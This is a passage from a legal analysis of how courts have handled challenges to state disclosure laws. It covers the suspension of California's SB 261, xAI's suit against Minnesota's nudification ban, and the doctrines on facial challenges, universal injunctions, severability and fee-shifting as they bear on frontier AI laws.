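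Eight days later the Ninth Circuit suspended enforcement of SB 261, but not of the companion law on emissions, SB 253. Its order was two sentences long and gave no reasons, according to Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Stays Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261*. The challengers withdrew their request to the Supreme Court. WilmerHale's *California's Climate Disclosure Laws* (2025) suggested that the judges might have doubted the law or only wanted to preserve the status quo during the appeal. They might have left SB 253 in force only because its first deadline was months away. California's lawmakers could not tell from the order what, if anything, they needed to fix.

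SB 261 had been suspended for 356 days when the Ninth Circuit ruled on November 9, 2026, that it was likely unconstitutional. The law remains blocked, so no company has yet had to file a report under it.

Some companies reported anyway, because the California Air Resources Board, which administers the law, invited voluntary reports. Carbon Pulse's *Only 1% of companies voluntarily disclose climate risk in California* (2026) reported that just over 50 companies had filed by January 9. DLA Piper's *Early SB 261 compliance trends* (2026) counted more than 130 by February 19, and Governance & Accountability Institute's *G&A and Ceres Research Finds Lessons in Initial Voluntary Reports* (2026) analyzed 154 filed through early May. Fewer than 6 percent of covered companies had filed by then, based on the Ninth Circuit's estimate of how many SB 261 covers.

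PwC's *California SB 261* found that 63 percent of the reports in an early sample were the company's first on climate risk, so the companies that filed were not just reposting old documents. Many had probably finished most of the work before the court acted, and DLA Piper thinks they wanted to be ready if the duty returned. Some of the companies that did not file may publish similar information elsewhere. Even so, the low number of filings casts some doubt on the Ninth Circuit's later suggestion that California could encourage voluntary disclosure instead of requiring it. It does not refute the suggestion, because the state offered companies no reward for filing.

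A similar suspension could matter more for an AI law. A climate report that arrives a year late still describes much the same company, but during a year-long suspension an AI developer could release, replace and withdraw a model without ever publishing its risk assessment.

### Three months too late in Minnesota

In 2026 Minnesota banned technology that "nudifies" people by adding realistic intimate body parts to images that did not show them. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits images, sued on July 27 and two days later asked Judge Donovan Frank to block the law before it took effect on August 1.

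Frank refused on July 31, writing that xAI's delay of nearly three months after the law was signed "suggests that harm is not immediate." On September 4 he also denied a preliminary injunction, mainly for the same reason. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he found no irreparable harm and thought the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state, but he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits. xAI appealed the same day.

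Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) objects that last-minute suits are common, that the potential fines are enormous, and that the law is badly drafted because it could cover people who edit pictures of themselves. These are serious points, particularly in a free speech case. But xAI had told the court that it would have to restrict its image editor on August 1, and on August 3 Techdirt could find no announcement of a change. Frank also had support from the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), it upheld the denial of an injunction against the state's election deepfake law, which a legislator had waited 16 months to challenge.

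xAI waited far longer in Colorado, almost two years after the governor signed SB24-205, and still got a pause, because the state agreed to it. Delay hurts a challenger mainly when the state resists.

A challenger can also sue too early. In a case about social media feeds, the Ninth Circuit (2025) refused to consider one challenge to an age-verification rule because the rule would not take effect until 2027. A developer that wants to stop New York's RAISE Act before January 1, 2027, now risks suing too late. The governor signed the final text in March 2026, and the Second Circuit, which covers New York, has been strict about delay. In *Citibank v. Citytrust* (1985), a trademark dispute, it overturned a preliminary injunction because Citibank had waited more than ten weeks to sue.

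### How much of a law can an early order block?

A developer that sues on time must then decide whether to challenge the whole law. *Moody v. NetChoice* makes such a facial challenge difficult before trial when it rests on free speech grounds. The Supreme Court said that a court must first determine everything the law covers, including which activities and companies. The court must then decide which of those applications violate the First Amendment and compare them with the rest.

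The parties in *Moody* had argued mostly about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The justices wanted to know whether the Texas and Florida laws also covered direct messages, Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy or payments on Venmo, and whether regulating those would be constitutional. Nobody had developed a factual record on these questions, so all nine justices agreed to send the cases back to the lower courts.

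NetChoice faced the same problem in March 2026, in the second appeal over California's law on children's online privacy and safety. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against a requirement that websites estimate users' ages, because NetChoice could not win a facial challenge to it without a developed record. The court kept the injunction against rules on data use and manipulative design, which it found too vague. A trade association that challenged an entire frontier AI law would need evidence about developers of different sizes and about every duty it wanted to block. Gathering that evidence takes months, but a challenger usually needs an injunction within weeks.

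An as-applied challenge is easier to prove because a developer knows its own business, but a win protects only that developer. *Trump v. CASA* (2025) similarly limits relief, even when a law is invalid for everyone. Several trial judges had blocked President Trump's birthright citizenship order nationwide. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that such "universal" injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave the federal courts. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief but may not go further just to protect other people. The case concerned a federal policy, but its reasoning also applies to injunctions against state laws.

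If xAI alone won an injunction against a disclosure duty, its competitors would still have to publish. There are some ways around this:

- A trade association can win relief for its members. The SB 261 suspension protected the members of the business groups that sued, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Ninth Circuit Grants Motion To Enjoin Enforcement of SB 261 Pending Appeal*.
- Plaintiffs can bring a class action, but a class must have too many members to sue together conveniently. There are probably too few large frontier developers for that.
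- *CASA* left open whether courts may still set aside a federal agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. That would matter for a federal compute threshold, though not for a state statute.

The state may also extend the relief to other companies itself, because an official who expects to lose to the next company has little reason to enforce the law against it. After the SB 261 order, the California Air Resources Board announced on its *Climate-Related Financial Risk* page that it would not enforce the January deadline against covered companies in general. Hurst, de Bernier and colleagues explain in *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* that ExxonMobil, which had brought its own suit, agreed with California to put the case on hold because the order already gave the company what it wanted.

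Severability determines how much of a law survives when part of it is invalid. A California court can cut out an invalid provision if the remaining text still makes grammatical sense, can work by itself, and would have passed the legislature anyway. In NetChoice's case, the trial judge had blocked the valid parts of the children's law along with an invalid provision that let companies fix violations before facing penalties. The Ninth Circuit lifted the block on the valid parts because NetChoice had not shown that lawmakers would have rejected them without the invalid provision.

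A challenge to one provision can block a whole law if that provision can't be severed. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) warns that the trial judge could block all of SB 253, including the reports that were due on November 10, if he finds that its rule on suppliers' and customers' emissions can't be separated from the rest. That outcome is much less likely for the three frontier laws because they have severability clauses.

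### Who sues, and who pays?

xAI sued over California's training-data law, while OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries and later supported Illinois's audit bill. Companies seldom explain such choices fully, but the stakes differ from law to law. Suppose a duty costs $2 million a year, a suit costs $1.5 million, and the company has a 30 percent chance of suspending the duty for a year. The expected saving is only $600,000, so suing makes no financial sense. If the duty would instead expose a secret worth $50 million, a 30 percent chance of protecting it is worth $15 million. These numbers are invented, but they may help explain why a developer challenged AB 2013, which has no exception for trade secrets, before anyone challenged SB 53, which allows redactions.

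A developer that already publishes a safety framework saves little by defeating a law that requires one, and the law makes its competitors do the same work. Besides paying legal fees, a company that sues may have to show a court how it built its datasets, or explain why it has not made changes that it said were unavoidable. *CASA* makes it harder to benefit from someone else's suit, which gives a company more reason to bring its own or to join a trade association. xAI may also object to these laws more strongly than its competitors do, as its speech claims suggest.

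States have to pay their own lawyers, and a state that loses a constitutional case usually has to pay the winner's lawyers too. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), Virginia drivers had won a preliminary injunction against a law that suspended their licenses over unpaid court fines, and the legislature then repealed the law. The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that the drivers could not recover their legal fees because they had never won a final ruling. Since that decision, a legislature that loses an early round can avoid paying the other side's lawyers by repealing or replacing the law before the case ends. Colorado acted before it had lost any ruling, though Chung mentioned avoiding "the costs of litigating" when he approved the pause in enforcing the state's AI law, as quoted in MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law* (2026).

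The threat of a lawsuit gives well-funded companies leverage over small states, which they could use even against a valid law. A legislature may drop a provision because it can't afford years of litigation, even if it would probably win. The threat can also improve a law by making its drafters pay attention to precedent. Techdirt complains that Minnesota's legislators ignored a state supreme court decision that had shown them how to write a valid law on intimate images.

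So far, the threat of lawsuits has not stopped states from regulating frontier developers. Illinois enacted the strictest of the three frontier laws in July 2026, after xAI sued California and Colorado.
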